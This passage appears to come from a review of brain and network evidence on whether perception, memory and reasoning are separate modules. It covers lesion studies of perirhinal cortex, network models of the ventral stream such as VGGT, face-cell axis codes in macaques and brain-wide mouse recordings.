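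H.M. and H.J.A. together provide a good double dissociation between forming new memories and recognising objects by sight. H.J.A. also provides some evidence that knowing what things look like is separate from seeing them, but the separation was not permanent. Riddoch, Humphreys and colleagues tested him again more than a decade later for *Memories Are Made of This* (1999). His drawings from memory had become harder to identify, and his descriptions included less about how things look. The researchers suggested that visual knowledge needs fresh input from perception to maintain it. If so, perception affects visual knowledge slowly, much as the rooms in Simon's building affect one another only over days.

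### Aphasia and reasoning

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. The language network, a set of areas in the left temporal and frontal lobes, handles both words and grammar in listening, reading, speaking and writing. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) collects cases of people with severe impairments in these abilities who can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what another person believes. Fedorenko and her colleagues also argue that intact language does not guarantee intact thought, so they count language and thought as doubly dissociated.

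The most direct test of logic is in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which studied two people with extensive damage to the language areas. Both scored at or below chance at understanding spoken and written sentences. In one task they saw a list of numbers change into another list, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In another they chose the pattern that completed a grid of shapes, and scored 25 and 26 out of 30. Kean and colleagues report that both patients' logical abilities were intact. They also scanned healthy adults and found that the language network responded little or not at all to the demands of reasoning. Finding rules activated a network that responds to many kinds of difficult task, while deduction activated areas outside both that network and the language network. If so, reasoning may not be a single part either.

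By contrast, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that patients who can't match single words to pictures reason badly. It argues that the well-known cases of preserved reasoning mostly involve people who have lost grammar but can still do this matching. These people may therefore have kept some inner speech. The objection applies to S.A., who was one of the two people Kean and colleagues tested and also took part in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. S.A. could not name a single picture aloud but did well at matching words to pictures.

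However, people with the most severe aphasia often have the largest lesions, which may also have destroyed areas for reasoning. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study of 17 people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. Some had almost normal cognition on non-verbal tests, and others had severe impairments of every kind. A person who reasons well with almost no language is better evidence than many people who have lost both abilities, because they could have lost both only because the areas for each are next to each other. Doubt remains about how much language S.A. and similar patients lack.

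The evidence indicates that people can reason about what they see without much help from the language system, whereas a vision-language model relies on its language model to do this. But these results don't separate reasoning from perception, because both patients had to see the shapes and keep them in mind to complete the grid.

### The dispute over perirhinal cortex

Scoville removed several brain areas at once, so H.M.'s case could not show whether each one served only memory. Perirhinal cortex became the test case for this question because it lies between the end of the ventral visual stream and the hippocampus.

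The first evidence that perirhinal cortex contributes to perception came from monkeys. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes experiments by Mark Buckley and David Gaffan in which monkeys with perirhinal damage made more errors than healthy ones in identifying familiar objects from a new viewpoint or within a complex scene. In *Selective Perceptual Impairments After Perirhinal Cortex Ablation* (2001), Buckley, Booth and colleagues then showed monkeys several images on a touch screen and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out. Any image was equally likely to be the odd one, so remembering past rewards could not help. Monkeys without perirhinal cortex did badly when they had to match different views of an object, but not when the odd image differed in colour or size.

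Elisabeth Murray, Timothy Bussey and Lisa Saksida argued that such results depend on how complex the objects are. For example, a monkey might choose among four toy cars with red or blue bodies and round or square wheels. It gets a reward for choosing red with round wheels or blue with square wheels, and nothing for the other two. Neither colour nor wheel shape alone predicts the reward, so the monkey needs to represent the combination. On this view, the progression from simple to complex features along the ventral stream continues into perirhinal cortex, which represents the most complex combinations, up to whole objects. Both perceiving and remembering an object use these representations, so damage to perirhinal cortex would impair either ability only when a task requires combining features.

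Larry Squire and his colleagues held that perirhinal cortex belongs to a system for declarative memory, the long-term memory for facts and events, and has no role in perception. They pointed to patients with perirhinal damage who did normally on apparently complex visual tasks. When patients failed a task, Squire's group suspected that it contained a hidden memory demand. Researchers who thought perirhinal cortex does have a role in perception replied that the tasks patients passed were too simple to need it. Barense and Lee, who had worked on the perceptual side of the debate, concede that experimenters judged for themselves which tasks were complex. Because there was no agreed measure of complexity, either side could explain away results that didn't fit its view.

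Brain scans of healthy people supported the perceptual view but did not settle the question. In *Perirhinal Contributions to Human Visual Perception*, Devlin and Price (2007) gave twelve volunteers a version of the odd-one-out task. Perirhinal cortex became more active than at rest only when the volunteers had to match an object across different views. Hard judgements of colour and shape did not have this effect, though people were about as accurate on them. But Devlin and Price could not rule out that people had used a stored memory of tigers, for example, to recognise each view as a tiger. Activity in an area of a healthy brain also doesn't show that the task needs that area.

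### Patients whose perception recovered

Barense, Groen and colleagues (2012), in *Intact Memory for Irrelevant Information Impairs Perception in Amnesia*, found a way to make the impairment appear and disappear. They showed people two unfamiliar objects side by side and asked whether they were the same. In the difficult condition, the objects shared most of their features, and similar features recurred across trials. Two patients had damage that included perirhinal cortex. Four others had similar memory problems, but their damage was mostly limited to the hippocampus.

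The two patients with perirhinal damage performed normally for the first 36 difficult trials, then did far worse than healthy people. The four with hippocampal damage performed normally throughout. Barense and colleagues suspected that features from earlier trials were interfering, so they put two easy trials, showing photographs of everyday objects, between one difficult trial and the next. Both patients then performed normally on the difficult trials. The impairment returned when the researchers replaced the photograph trials with more trials of the same kind as the difficult ones. It disappeared again when they brought the photographs back, so the patients had not simply become tired.

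Barense and colleagues propose that the patients could compare single features, using visual areas that the damage had spared. This worked until those areas had stored so many similar features from earlier trials that a new one no longer stood out, so the patients' memory for old features interfered with their perception of new objects. Healthy people could instead rely on a representation of the whole object, which was new on every trial.

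This failure is hard to classify as one of perception or memory. Both objects were on the screen the whole time, so the patients did not need to recall anything. But something left over from earlier trials caused the failure, and a supporter of the single-memory-system view could reasonably call that memory. The experiment also cannot exclude a role for working memory, since people looked back and forth between the objects. Barense and colleagues prefer to say that the patients lacked a kind of representation, and that this affected both perception and memory. The results fit that account well, although only two people showed the effect.

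### Monkeys that showed no impairment

Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*, tried to remove the memory demand. They noted that even the odd-one-out task requires some memory, because an animal has to look at the images in turn and remember which ones it has already examined. Their monkeys saw one image at a time, a computer-made blend of a cat and a dog, and judged which animal it resembled more. A monkey released a bar during a red signal for "cat" or waited for a green signal for "dog", and the image stayed visible while it responded.

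Eldridge and colleagues compared three monkeys without rhinal cortex (which includes perirhinal and entorhinal cortex), three without area TE (the last part of the ventral visual stream) and three that had undergone no surgery. The monkeys without TE were worse at classifying blended images that were close to half cat and half dog, and they got much worse when a checkerboard mask covered part of the image. They were also impaired on large numbers of new blends that they could not have memorised. The monkeys without rhinal cortex matched the healthy ones in every experiment. The researchers concluded that object perception ends in TE and that earlier studies had probably picked up memory problems.

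They had designed the images to share many features because, on the perceptual view, such images would require perirhinal cortex. The absence of any impairment was therefore serious evidence against that view, even with only three animals in each group.

### A network as a stand-in for the ventral stream

Resolving the dispute required a measure of what the ventral visual stream can do by itself. Bonnen, Yamins and Wagner used an artificial neural network to approximate the stream in *When the ventral visual stream is not enough* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021). Networks trained to classify photographs have layers whose responses predict those of neurons in the ventral stream. Earlier layers correspond better to area V4, and later layers to inferotemporal cortex, which includes TE.

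The researchers ran the images from an odd-one-out trial through the network and recorded the responses of a layer that resembled inferotemporal cortex. They then compared these responses in pairs and chose the image least similar to the others. The network kept an exact record of its response to every image, so forgetting could not cause an error. If the network solved a task, the ventral stream was presumably sufficient to solve it, so the task could not show whether perirhinal cortex has a role in perception.

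Barense and Lee describe how Bonnen and colleagues applied this to 30 published experiments from both sides of the debate. The network got essentially everything right in 14 of them, including some of Barense's own, so those experiments had no bearing on the question. In another 14, where the network made more mistakes, patients with perirhinal damage did about as well as the network, and they did worse on the tasks where the network did worse. People with an intact perirhinal cortex did better than both the patients and the network.

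A network might do worse than people simply because it is a poor model of the ventral stream. Jonathan Winawer, a vision scientist who reviewed a later paper by Bonnen and Eldridge, raised this objection, noting that standard networks lack the recurrent connections that help the brain with difficult images. The patients' results partly answer it. If the network were less capable than the ventral stream, patients with an intact ventral stream but no perirhinal cortex should have done better than the network, but they didn't. This reasoning assumes that their damage had not spread into the ventral stream.

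Bonnen and colleagues also did a check that used neurons instead of a network. Other researchers had recorded responses to a set of objects in macaque inferotemporal cortex, and Bonnen and colleagues calculated how well a weighted sum of those responses would do on odd-one-out trials. The 297 people who did the same trials scored about 24 percentage points higher. Recordings sample only a small fraction of the neurons, and the brain may be able to combine their responses in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Even so, the network and the recordings have different weaknesses and lead to the same conclusion.

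Bonnen and Eldridge then applied the method to Eldridge's monkey experiments in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023). They trained a simple classifier to tell cats from dogs using the network's responses to four-fifths of the images, and tested it on the rest. As the proportion of dog in the images changed, the classifier's choices closely followed those of monkeys both with and without rhinal cortex.

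This match could have been an accident of the images, because neighbouring blends look so alike that a classifier working directly from the pixels also did about as well as the monkeys. When Bonnen and Eldridge tested both classifiers on blends of cats and dogs they had never seen, the pixel classifier no longer predicted the monkeys' choices, but the network-based one still did. However, the network-based classifier failed to reproduce their choices on individual images, so it approximates the monkeys' overall performance but not how a monkey decides.

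The ventral stream alone was probably enough for the cat-and-dog tasks, so monkeys without rhinal cortex would have done normally whichever theory was right. Bonnen and Eldridge withdrew the 2018 conclusion for this reason. That removes a piece of evidence against perirhinal involvement but adds none for it. Much of the other evidence from monkeys is hard to recheck, because Bonnen and Eldridge asked for the images from several earlier studies and obtained only those of Eldridge and Buckley.

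### Several glances

People with intact brains can do better than the ventral stream. They took longer over the trials where a weighted sum of neural responses did badly, which was a clue to how they do it. In *Algorithmic and architectural constraints on human 3D visual inferences*, Bonnen, Wagner and Yamins (2024) tested whether the extra time mattered. They showed people an object for a tenth of a second, replaced it with visual noise, and asked which of two images contained the same object. With so little time, people were no more accurate than the recordings from inferotemporal cortex would allow, but with unlimited time they were clearly better.

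Bonnen and colleagues then used images from an earlier study of patients. Healthy people who saw the images only briefly performed much like patients with damage to medial temporal cortex, which includes perirhinal cortex. Healthy people who could look longer did better than those patients.

People needed eye movements as well as time, because they see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze and move their eyes about three times a second to collect it. In a laboratory experiment, people who had to keep looking at the centre of the screen did significantly worse than people who could move their eyes, even with unlimited time to study the object. People who were free to look around tended to look at the same places as each other, and these were not simply the most eye-catching parts of the image.

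The fuller version of this work, *Medial temporal cortex supports object perception by integrating over visuospatial sequences* (Bonnen, Wagner and Yamins, 2025), concludes that the ventral stream extracts many features in a single glance and that medial temporal cortex combines the results of several glances. Barense and Lee credit an earlier version of this idea, that perirhinal cortex combines features gathered from several parts of an object, to *It does not look odd to me*, a 2013 study by Erez, Lee and Barense of amnesic patients' perceptual problems and eye movements. The similarity between patients and healthy people given only a brief look is suggestive but not conclusive, because a brief look and a brain lesion can lower scores by the same amount for different reasons.

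### Is the missing ingredient memory?

Researchers can now use a newer kind of network to study what combining glances requires. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a network trained on sets of pictures of the same scene taken from different positions. It learned to predict how far away every point was, where the camera had been, and how uncertain those predictions were. It had no training on the test, in which it had to pick the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. The objects included chairs, tables and abstract shapes that nobody had seen before.

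Bonnen and colleagues gave VGGT the images in pairs and recorded its confidence for each pair. Two views of the same object contain many matching points, so confidence should be high, and it should fall when the objects differ. They took the image whose pairings had the lowest confidence as VGGT's answer. To put different versions of the test on one scale, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 means chance and 100% means no errors:

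normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

With three images, random guessing would be correct on one in three trials. The last column shows each average converted back to a percentage of correct answers on a three-image trial.

| | Normalised accuracy | Equivalent with three images |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 89% |
| People | 78.9% | 86% |
| DINOv2, a single-image network | 28.5% | 52% |

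The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. VGGT's encoder, DINOv2, processes each image separately, and VGGT's later layers combine the results. Even the best of the larger versions of DINOv2 reached only about half of people's accuracy.

Part of the gap between DINOv2 and VGGT in the table may come from the method of scoring, because Bonnen and colleagues scored DINOv2 by the similarity of its responses to whole images and VGGT by its confidence in matching them. Of the four networks trained on multiple views, only VGGT reached human accuracy. DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3 did not, so the results don't fully support Bonnen and colleagues' claim that multi-view learning is sufficient for human-level perception of 3D shape.

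Roughly the same trials were also difficult for VGGT and for people. Human accuracy was 63.0% on the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% where it was most confident. People were slower on the trials where the correct answer emerged in a later layer of the network. This correlation between response time and layer was 0.80 across groups of trials, but only 0.16 once the researchers allowed for VGGT's confidence. They accept that the same problems may be hard for people and the network even if they solve them differently.

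Perirhinal patients may be unable to remember one view while looking at the next, but that kind of deficit can't explain DINOv2's failure. The scoring method had a perfect record of DINOv2's responses to all three images, and it still failed on most trials after correcting for guessing. VGGT didn't need to remember a view either, because it received both images of a pair together. It did better because it found which part of one image corresponds to which part of the other. Bonnen and colleagues describe the encoder as frozen, so VGGT's later layers could use only what DINOv2 had already extracted. By the data-processing inequality, the information they used must have been in the encoder's output, in a form that a simple comparison of whole images could not exploit.

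On this evidence, the missing ability is mainly integration across views. It makes sense to call this perception, because it produces a judgement about the shape of objects in plain sight. VGGT does rely on memory in one sense, because its weights store what it learned in training about how scenes change with viewpoint, but any network that recognises anything relies on memory in that sense. VGGT kept no record of particular objects or past trials, which is the kind of memory that H.M. lost.

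Unlike VGGT, a person takes in fine detail from only one small area at a time, so they have to retain the last glance while making the next one. Eldridge and colleagues called that a memory demand, and Bonnen and colleagues call it part of perceiving an object. Both are describing the same second or two of activity, and the lesion evidence gives no reason to prefer either name. We can't tell from the patients whether perirhinal cortex holds the earlier glance, combines it with the new one or does both, because either failure would lead to the same wrong answer.

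VGGT has a separate encoder that processes each image without information from the others. It passes a detailed description of each image to a later part, which combines them. Recognising a shape from several views can therefore be divided between parts, but the boundary falls within perception. A system that reduced each view to a label before comparing them would lose the information about shape.

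### What lesions leave open

Brains change after damage, so a normal score after a lesion shows only that a brain can manage without the area, not that healthy brains don't use it. In the first of the cat-and-dog experiments, monkeys without area TE learned more slowly than healthy ones but had caught up by the fourteenth time they saw the images. Someone who tested them only then might have concluded that TE hardly mattered. Eldridge and colleagues had removed rhinal cortex several years before testing, and they thought it unlikely that those monkeys' brains had reorganised in response to the tests, but the brains could still have adapted more generally in the years between. Devlin and Price add that patients may solve a visual puzzle in an unusual way, for example by describing the images to themselves in words.

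Natural injuries rarely follow anatomical boundaries. An infection or accident can destroy neighbouring areas and cut fibres that pass through, and a scan may not show whether some of the damaged tissue still works. Devlin and Price suggest that surviving tissue could explain why some patients with apparently complete perirhinal damage did well on perceptual tests. Surgery in animals is more precise, but Eldridge and colleagues still removed entorhinal cortex along with perirhinal cortex. This would have made it impossible to tell which area was responsible for an impairment, but their monkeys were unimpaired, so the extra damage does not weaken the result.

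Lesions also reveal small areas with no substitute more readily than networks whose parts do similar jobs. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that early neurologists found the small areas for planning speech movements and for perceiving speech, but missed the larger network that handles words and grammar, because a small lesion in one part of it causes no severe or lasting loss. Looking for selective impairments therefore tends to find the brain's most module-like parts, and a map based on such impairments will make the brain look more modular than it is.

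Scans of healthy people can mislead because a brain area may be active during a task that doesn't require it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required* found that the language areas become active when people judge events in pictures, even though the task involves no words. But two patients who had lost most of those areas could still make the judgements.

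## Where perceptual, memory and decision signals appear in the brain

*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that within 150 milliseconds of an image appearing, neurons in inferotemporal cortex carry information about the object in a form that predicts how people will respond to it. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) argues that the brain achieves this rapid "core" recognition through "reflexive, largely feedforward computations" that end in inferotemporal cortex. This is the best evidence from recordings for a separate recognition stage, because an animal's memories and goals have little time to influence the result if signals pass only once from the eye to the end of the ventral visual stream.

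Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, tested whether object recognition needs recurrent connections (feedback and lateral ones) as well as a single feedforward pass. If it does, primates should do better on some images than artificial networks without such connections, and the brain should take longer to process those images. They found hundreds of "challenge" images on which primates outperformed the networks. In macaques, the object's identity could be read from inferotemporal cortex about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for ones that the networks handled as well as the animals did. The networks also predicted about half of the variation in the earliest inferotemporal responses, but less than a fifth of the variation in responses 150 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared.

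Studies of people support the same conclusion. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that when people saw images more briefly, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier but information about the object's category peaked later. The brain apparently made up for the interrupted first pass with further processing, which the study traced to early visual cortex. *Beyond core object recognition* makes a similar argument about partly hidden objects.

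Recurrence alone is not evidence against a recognition module, because signals can circulate inside a module without information entering from outside. Kar and colleagues saw the same late solutions in monkeys that were only looking at the images, so the extra processing did not depend on having a task. A loop through areas outside the visual system would be stronger evidence against a module. Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent pathways between the prefrontal and inferior temporal cortex*, conclude that connections with prefrontal cortex are critical even for core recognition. If they are right, the ventral stream doesn't recognise every object alone, although the prefrontal signals might help to interpret the image without carrying any of the animal's beliefs or goals.

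### How the same cells see and remember a face

Recognising a face as familiar requires memory. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the cells that represent a face also hold the memory of it. The team recorded from three macaque face patches, small regions where most cells respond mainly to faces. The patches were AM (the last face patch in inferotemporal cortex), one in perirhinal cortex, and one at the tip of the temporal lobe.

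Cells in these patches follow what researchers call an axis code. Let **f** be a list of numbers describing a face, such as the positions of its features and the texture of its skin. A cell's response *r* is approximately

*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀,

where *c*₀ is a constant and **c** is a list of weights, one for each number in **f**. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, which is the direction of change in a face that raises its response fastest. Changes at right angles to the axis have no effect on the cell.

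Here is an invented cell that receives two numbers, the width of the face and the spacing of the eyes. At first its weights are 10 and 0, and its constant is 5, so it responds only to width. The last two columns show the cell's responses if they were half as strong, and if its axis rotated to give weights of 0 and 10.

| Face | Width | Eye spacing | Original response | Half as strong | Rotated axis |
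|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 35 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 35 | 17.5 | 25 |

Weakening the cell's responses keeps the faces in the same order, with C highest, but rotating its axis puts A highest. Any area that still decoded the cell's responses by the old axis would then misclassify a narrow face as a wide one.

She and colleagues measured each cell's axis with 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces. They mixed in 36 familiar faces, including those of nine monkeys that the animals knew personally and others that the animals had seen daily in pictures and videos for at least a month. The researchers then calculated a second axis from the familiar faces alone. An axis based on only 36 faces is a rough estimate, so for a fair comparison they also calculated one from 36 unfamiliar faces left out of the main set.

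Familiar and unfamiliar faces gave similar axes at first, but in AM the axes began to diverge 105 milliseconds after a face appeared. They diverged somewhat later in the perirhinal patch, and much more weakly at the tip of the temporal lobe. A decoder trained on unfamiliar faces could reconstruct the features of familiar ones from the early responses but did badly with the late responses, as expected from the invented example. Lowering the contrast of the faces weakened the responses without rotating the axis. The rotation also remained when the researchers compared sets of familiar and unfamiliar faces with closely matched features.

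The same cells represent what a face looks like and, a little later, represent it differently depending on whether the monkey knows it. This is good evidence against separate sets of cells for perception and memory. It is weaker evidence that the two occur at separate times, because She and colleagues could tell familiar from unfamiliar faces using AM's responses at 95 milliseconds, as soon as the cells responded to faces. By then, familiarity had shifted the whole set of responses but had not yet rotated the axes. Months of exposure may have changed the connections that carry the first signals, in which case a separate memory system would not need to send anything back.

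Perirhinal cortex was the obvious candidate for sending such a signal, given its connections and the lesion evidence, so she and her colleagues silenced the perirhinal patch with a drug while recording from 85 cells in AM. This changed how strongly many of the cells responded, but the axis still rotated for familiar faces, and the researchers could decode familiarity as well as before. They also found the rotation in an earlier face patch that sends signals to AM. They conclude that the mechanism is probably within inferotemporal cortex.

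However, the monkeys already knew the faces when the experiment began, so perirhinal cortex could still have been necessary for learning them. Higuchi and Miyashita (1996) found that lesions of perirhinal and entorhinal cortex impair the formation of memory-related responses in inferotemporal cortex. One brain area might help another learn and no longer be needed afterwards.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to people. *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded from electrodes in the brains of surgical patients who looked at 500 pictures of 50 celebrities. Responses in the patients' visual cortex followed the preferred axis about equally well for celebrities they recognised (average correlation 0.40) and those they didn't (0.38). Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so the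 study might have missed the effect if rotations in different directions cancelled out, though that possibility is not evidence that people have it.

Li and colleagues also found that familiar and unfamiliar faces differed more in the medial temporal lobe than in visual cortex, and that familiarity was associated with more coordinated rhythms between the two areas. These findings support both specialisation and integration. In *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture within one area. They compared patients' brain recordings with three descriptions of the same pictures: how they look, what they mean, and how likely people in general are to remember them. Part of the temporal lobe's visual cortex reflected all three, but the electrodes that carried one kind of information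 were no more likely than chance to carry another. A map that gives each area a single label would therefore hide both the range of functions an area can serve and any division of labour inside it.

### A map of the whole mouse brain

In most recording studies, researchers choose a few areas where they already expect to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, instead placed probes on a grid. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, made with 699 probes that passed through 279 brain areas. The main analyses cover the 201 areas with enough clearly isolated neurons.

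All the mice did the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a delay. The patch varied from very clear to invisible. After the first 90 trials, it appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the more common side switched without warning. When the patch was invisible, a mouse could still do better than chance by keeping track of which side had been more common, and the mice were right on 58.7% of these trials.

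Signals about movement and reward were widespread. Meshulam and colleagues could decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas, and whether the mouse had just received water from nearly all of them. Much of the reward signal probably reflects movement too, since it rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the mouse's licking. Signals about the visual stimulus were far more localised. A companion paper on the same mice reports significant information about which side the stimulus was on in 40 areas.

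Even some of those 40 may not have been responding to the stimulus. Trained mice chose correctly on 81.4% of trials, so a decoder could identify the side of the stimulus on 81.4% of trials from an area that carried information only about the mouse's choice, and on 80% from an area that carried information only about the current block. Meshulam and colleagues therefore also compared trials on which the stimulus was on different sides but the choice and the block were the same. In this comparison, 0.5% of neurons fired differently depending on the side of the stimulus. In a similar comparison of activity in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% fired differently depending on the choice.

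These percentages are more useful for comparison than as estimates of how many neurons take part. A neuron in visual cortex responds to only a small part of the scene, and many of the recorded neurons presumably responded to parts where the stimulus didn't appear. A more sensitive method, which pooled the recordings of each area across mice, found stimulus signals in 104 areas. The number of areas found to represent something therefore depends heavily on the method, and failing to find a signal doesn't show that it is absent.

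The timing gives clearer evidence of specialisation. Activity that distinguished left from right stimuli appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the mouse's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. It reached primary visual cortex at 42 milliseconds, further visual areas at 57 and 78, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at 100 to 120. The signal was brief in the visual areas but built up gradually alongside the choice in the later ones.

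Signals about the coming choice appeared in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum before the mouse moved. Meshulam and colleagues say this rules out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces the behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong, because an area can receive a copy of a decision without helping to make it. They acknowledge that their data can't show whether each system makes its own contribution.

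### Expectations in early visual areas

The companion paper, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for brain signals of the mouse's expectation about which side the patch would appear on. Theories differ on whether the brain combines expectations with sensory evidence only at a late stage, just before the animal acts, or in every area, which would require expectations to reach even the earliest visual areas.

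Findling and colleagues decoded the expectation from activity between 600 and 100 milliseconds before the patch appeared, when the mouse had nothing to respond to yet. They found it in 73 of 242 areas (about 30%), whereas about 12 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. A stricter analysis, which added images of activity across the surface of the cortex and corrected for the number of tests, left 58 areas (24%). The areas with this signal included the primary visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus.

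Probes drift slowly in the brain, so the recorded activity changes slowly, and the mouse's expectation also changes slowly over a block. Two unrelated quantities that both change slowly will often appear to be related by chance. To guard against this, the researchers generated trial sequences that the mouse had never experienced, using the same rules as the real ones, and tried to decode those from the recordings. They counted an area only if they could decode the real sequence better than almost all of the invented ones.

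This expectation was a form of memory. The mice seemed to base it on a running average of their own recent choices, and the brain activity reflected the last five or six choices. When the patch was invisible, the mice tended to choose the side that the decoded expectation favoured.

The finding weakens the argument that recognition is too fast for memory to affect it. If recognition takes 150 milliseconds, a memory retrieved after the image appears may well arrive too late, but an expectation already in the visual system would not. The finding doesn't show that the expectation changes how the mouse sees the patch, because an area can carry two signals without one altering the other.

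Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, studied mice that judged whether a sound was mostly high or mostly low. One choice earned a larger reward for a block of trials, which biased the mice towards it. All three cortical areas the researchers analysed, including auditory cortex, carried information about this bias. Even so, the researchers could decode the sound from auditory cortex regardless of which choice earned more reward, and they found the choice mainly in secondary motor cortex. The information the mice needed from one trial to the next was widespread, while each sound and choice was processed more locally.

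Movement could instead explain such results. A mouse that expects the patch on the left may lean or look to the left, and neurons that respond to posture or eye position would then seem to carry the expectation. Findling and colleagues could decode the expectation from video of the mouse's body in 65 of 171 sessions. When they removed the part of the expectation that the video predicted, they could still decode the rest from the brain. In early visual areas, they could also still decode the expectation after removing the part that eye position predicted.

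The strength of this evidence depends on how completely the video analysis captured the movements. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, predicted the activity of more than 50,000 mouse neurons from video. A neural network that learned from the whole video explained more of the activity than the tracked positions of the nose, jaw and tongue did, with an average improvement of 330%. Findling and colleagues tracked more than those three points, but a richer analysis might still have found movements that theirs missed. Their result is good evidence that where the mouse was looking does not fully explain the early visual signal, but somewhat weaker evidence that movement plays no part in it.

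### Gathering evidence over time

A decision about an ambiguous scene often requires adding up evidence over time, which involves perception, short-lived memory and judgement. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) used a task that separates these from movement. Mice watched drifting stripes whose speed varied randomly every 50 milliseconds, and licked a spout when they detected a lasting increase in speed. This increase came after 3 to 15.5 seconds, and the trial ended if the mice licked or ran earlier. The researchers could therefore study how neurons responded to brief, random increases in speed while the mouse kept still.

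The mice combined evidence over time. Two fast moments within a quarter of a second of each other were more likely to trigger a lick than their separate effects would predict, which would not happen if the mice were just waiting for one unusually fast moment.

In most of the recorded areas, a small fraction of neurons usually responded to the random changes in speed. In early visual areas the responses were brief, and a second fast moment produced no larger response than the first, even when it came only a tenth of a second later. In the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, cerebellum and parts of the midbrain, responses lasted hundreds of milliseconds longer, so the response to a second fast moment could add to the response to the first. These areas had turned the visual signal into something closer to a running total.

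Khilkevich and colleagues also recorded from six mice that had seen the same stripes but received rewards at random. In these mice, the visual system and parts of the midbrain responded to speed, but the frontal cortex, striatum and cerebellum showed no prominent response. Learning had apparently spread the evidence across the brain. This supports both separation and integration, because visual areas still specialised in tracking the stimulus, while the memory and the decision involved many areas together. A map made in highly trained animals may therefore show a more integrated brain than one made in untrained animals of the same species.

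The study shows that a signal can be present before it has its obvious effect. As evidence built up, activity in the motor areas rose in a pattern separate from the one that accompanied licking, so the mouse could prepare to lick without licking. Similarly, a face cell's response stays the same when a face changes at right angles to the cell's axis. Once the lick began, the first pattern collapsed and the licking pattern replaced it. A decoder would have detected the coming action in these areas well before they did anything to move the tongue.

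### Working memory in visual cortex

The running total lasts for less than a second, but people can remember what something looked like for much longer. Researchers disagree about whether visual cortex helps them do it. In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas* (2009), Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong showed people two striped patterns at different angles and then told them which one to remember. Harrison and Tong could decode the remembered angle from scans of early visual areas taken during the next 11 seconds. People had seen both patterns on every trial, so an after-effect of seeing them could not easily explain the result.

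This suggested that the brain stores visual details in the same areas that first process them. But those areas must also process whatever the person looks at next. Katherine Bettencourt and Yaoda Xu tested this in *Decoding the content of visual short-term memory under distraction in occipital and parietal areas* (2016) by showing people irrelevant pictures while they were remembering. The distraction did not impair people's memory, but it strongly affected how well the researchers could decode the memory from visual cortex. Decoding from an area of the parietal lobe remained steady. If memory stays the same when the signal in visual cortex weakens, people probably don't depend on that signal, at least when another area holds a copy of the memory.

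*Coexisting representations of sensory and mnemonic information in human visual cortex* (Rademaker, Chunharas and Serences, 2019) found that early visual areas could represent a remembered pattern and a newly seen one at the same time. In a second experiment, distractions that disrupted the remembered pattern in visual cortex also made people's memory less precise. This would be expected if people were relying on visual cortex to remember the pattern, but the distractions could also have damaged a memory held elsewhere, with visual cortex reflecting that damage.

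The macaque study by Parto-Dezfouli and colleagues fits either view. Prefrontal signals strengthened visual information in area V4 during working memory, which could mean that V4 stores the memory under prefrontal control or that it receives a copy of a memory stored elsewhere. There is strong evidence that visual cortex can hold the contents of working memory, but the evidence that people's working memory depends on this is still mixed.

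### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

The brain does not necessarily use every signal that an experimenter can decode, and the face experiments show how a decoder can mislead. Many earlier studies had found weaker responses to familiar images and interpreted this as the memory signal. She and colleagues also found weaker responses when they showed 34 familiar images for every 16 unfamiliar ones. But when they showed 36 familiar faces among 1,000 unfamiliar ones, the familiar faces produced stronger responses. A decoder trained on the first experiment to classify weak responses as familiar would have given the wrong answer in the second. The strength of the response probably depended on how surprising a familiar face was, whereas the rotated axis was much the same in both experiments.

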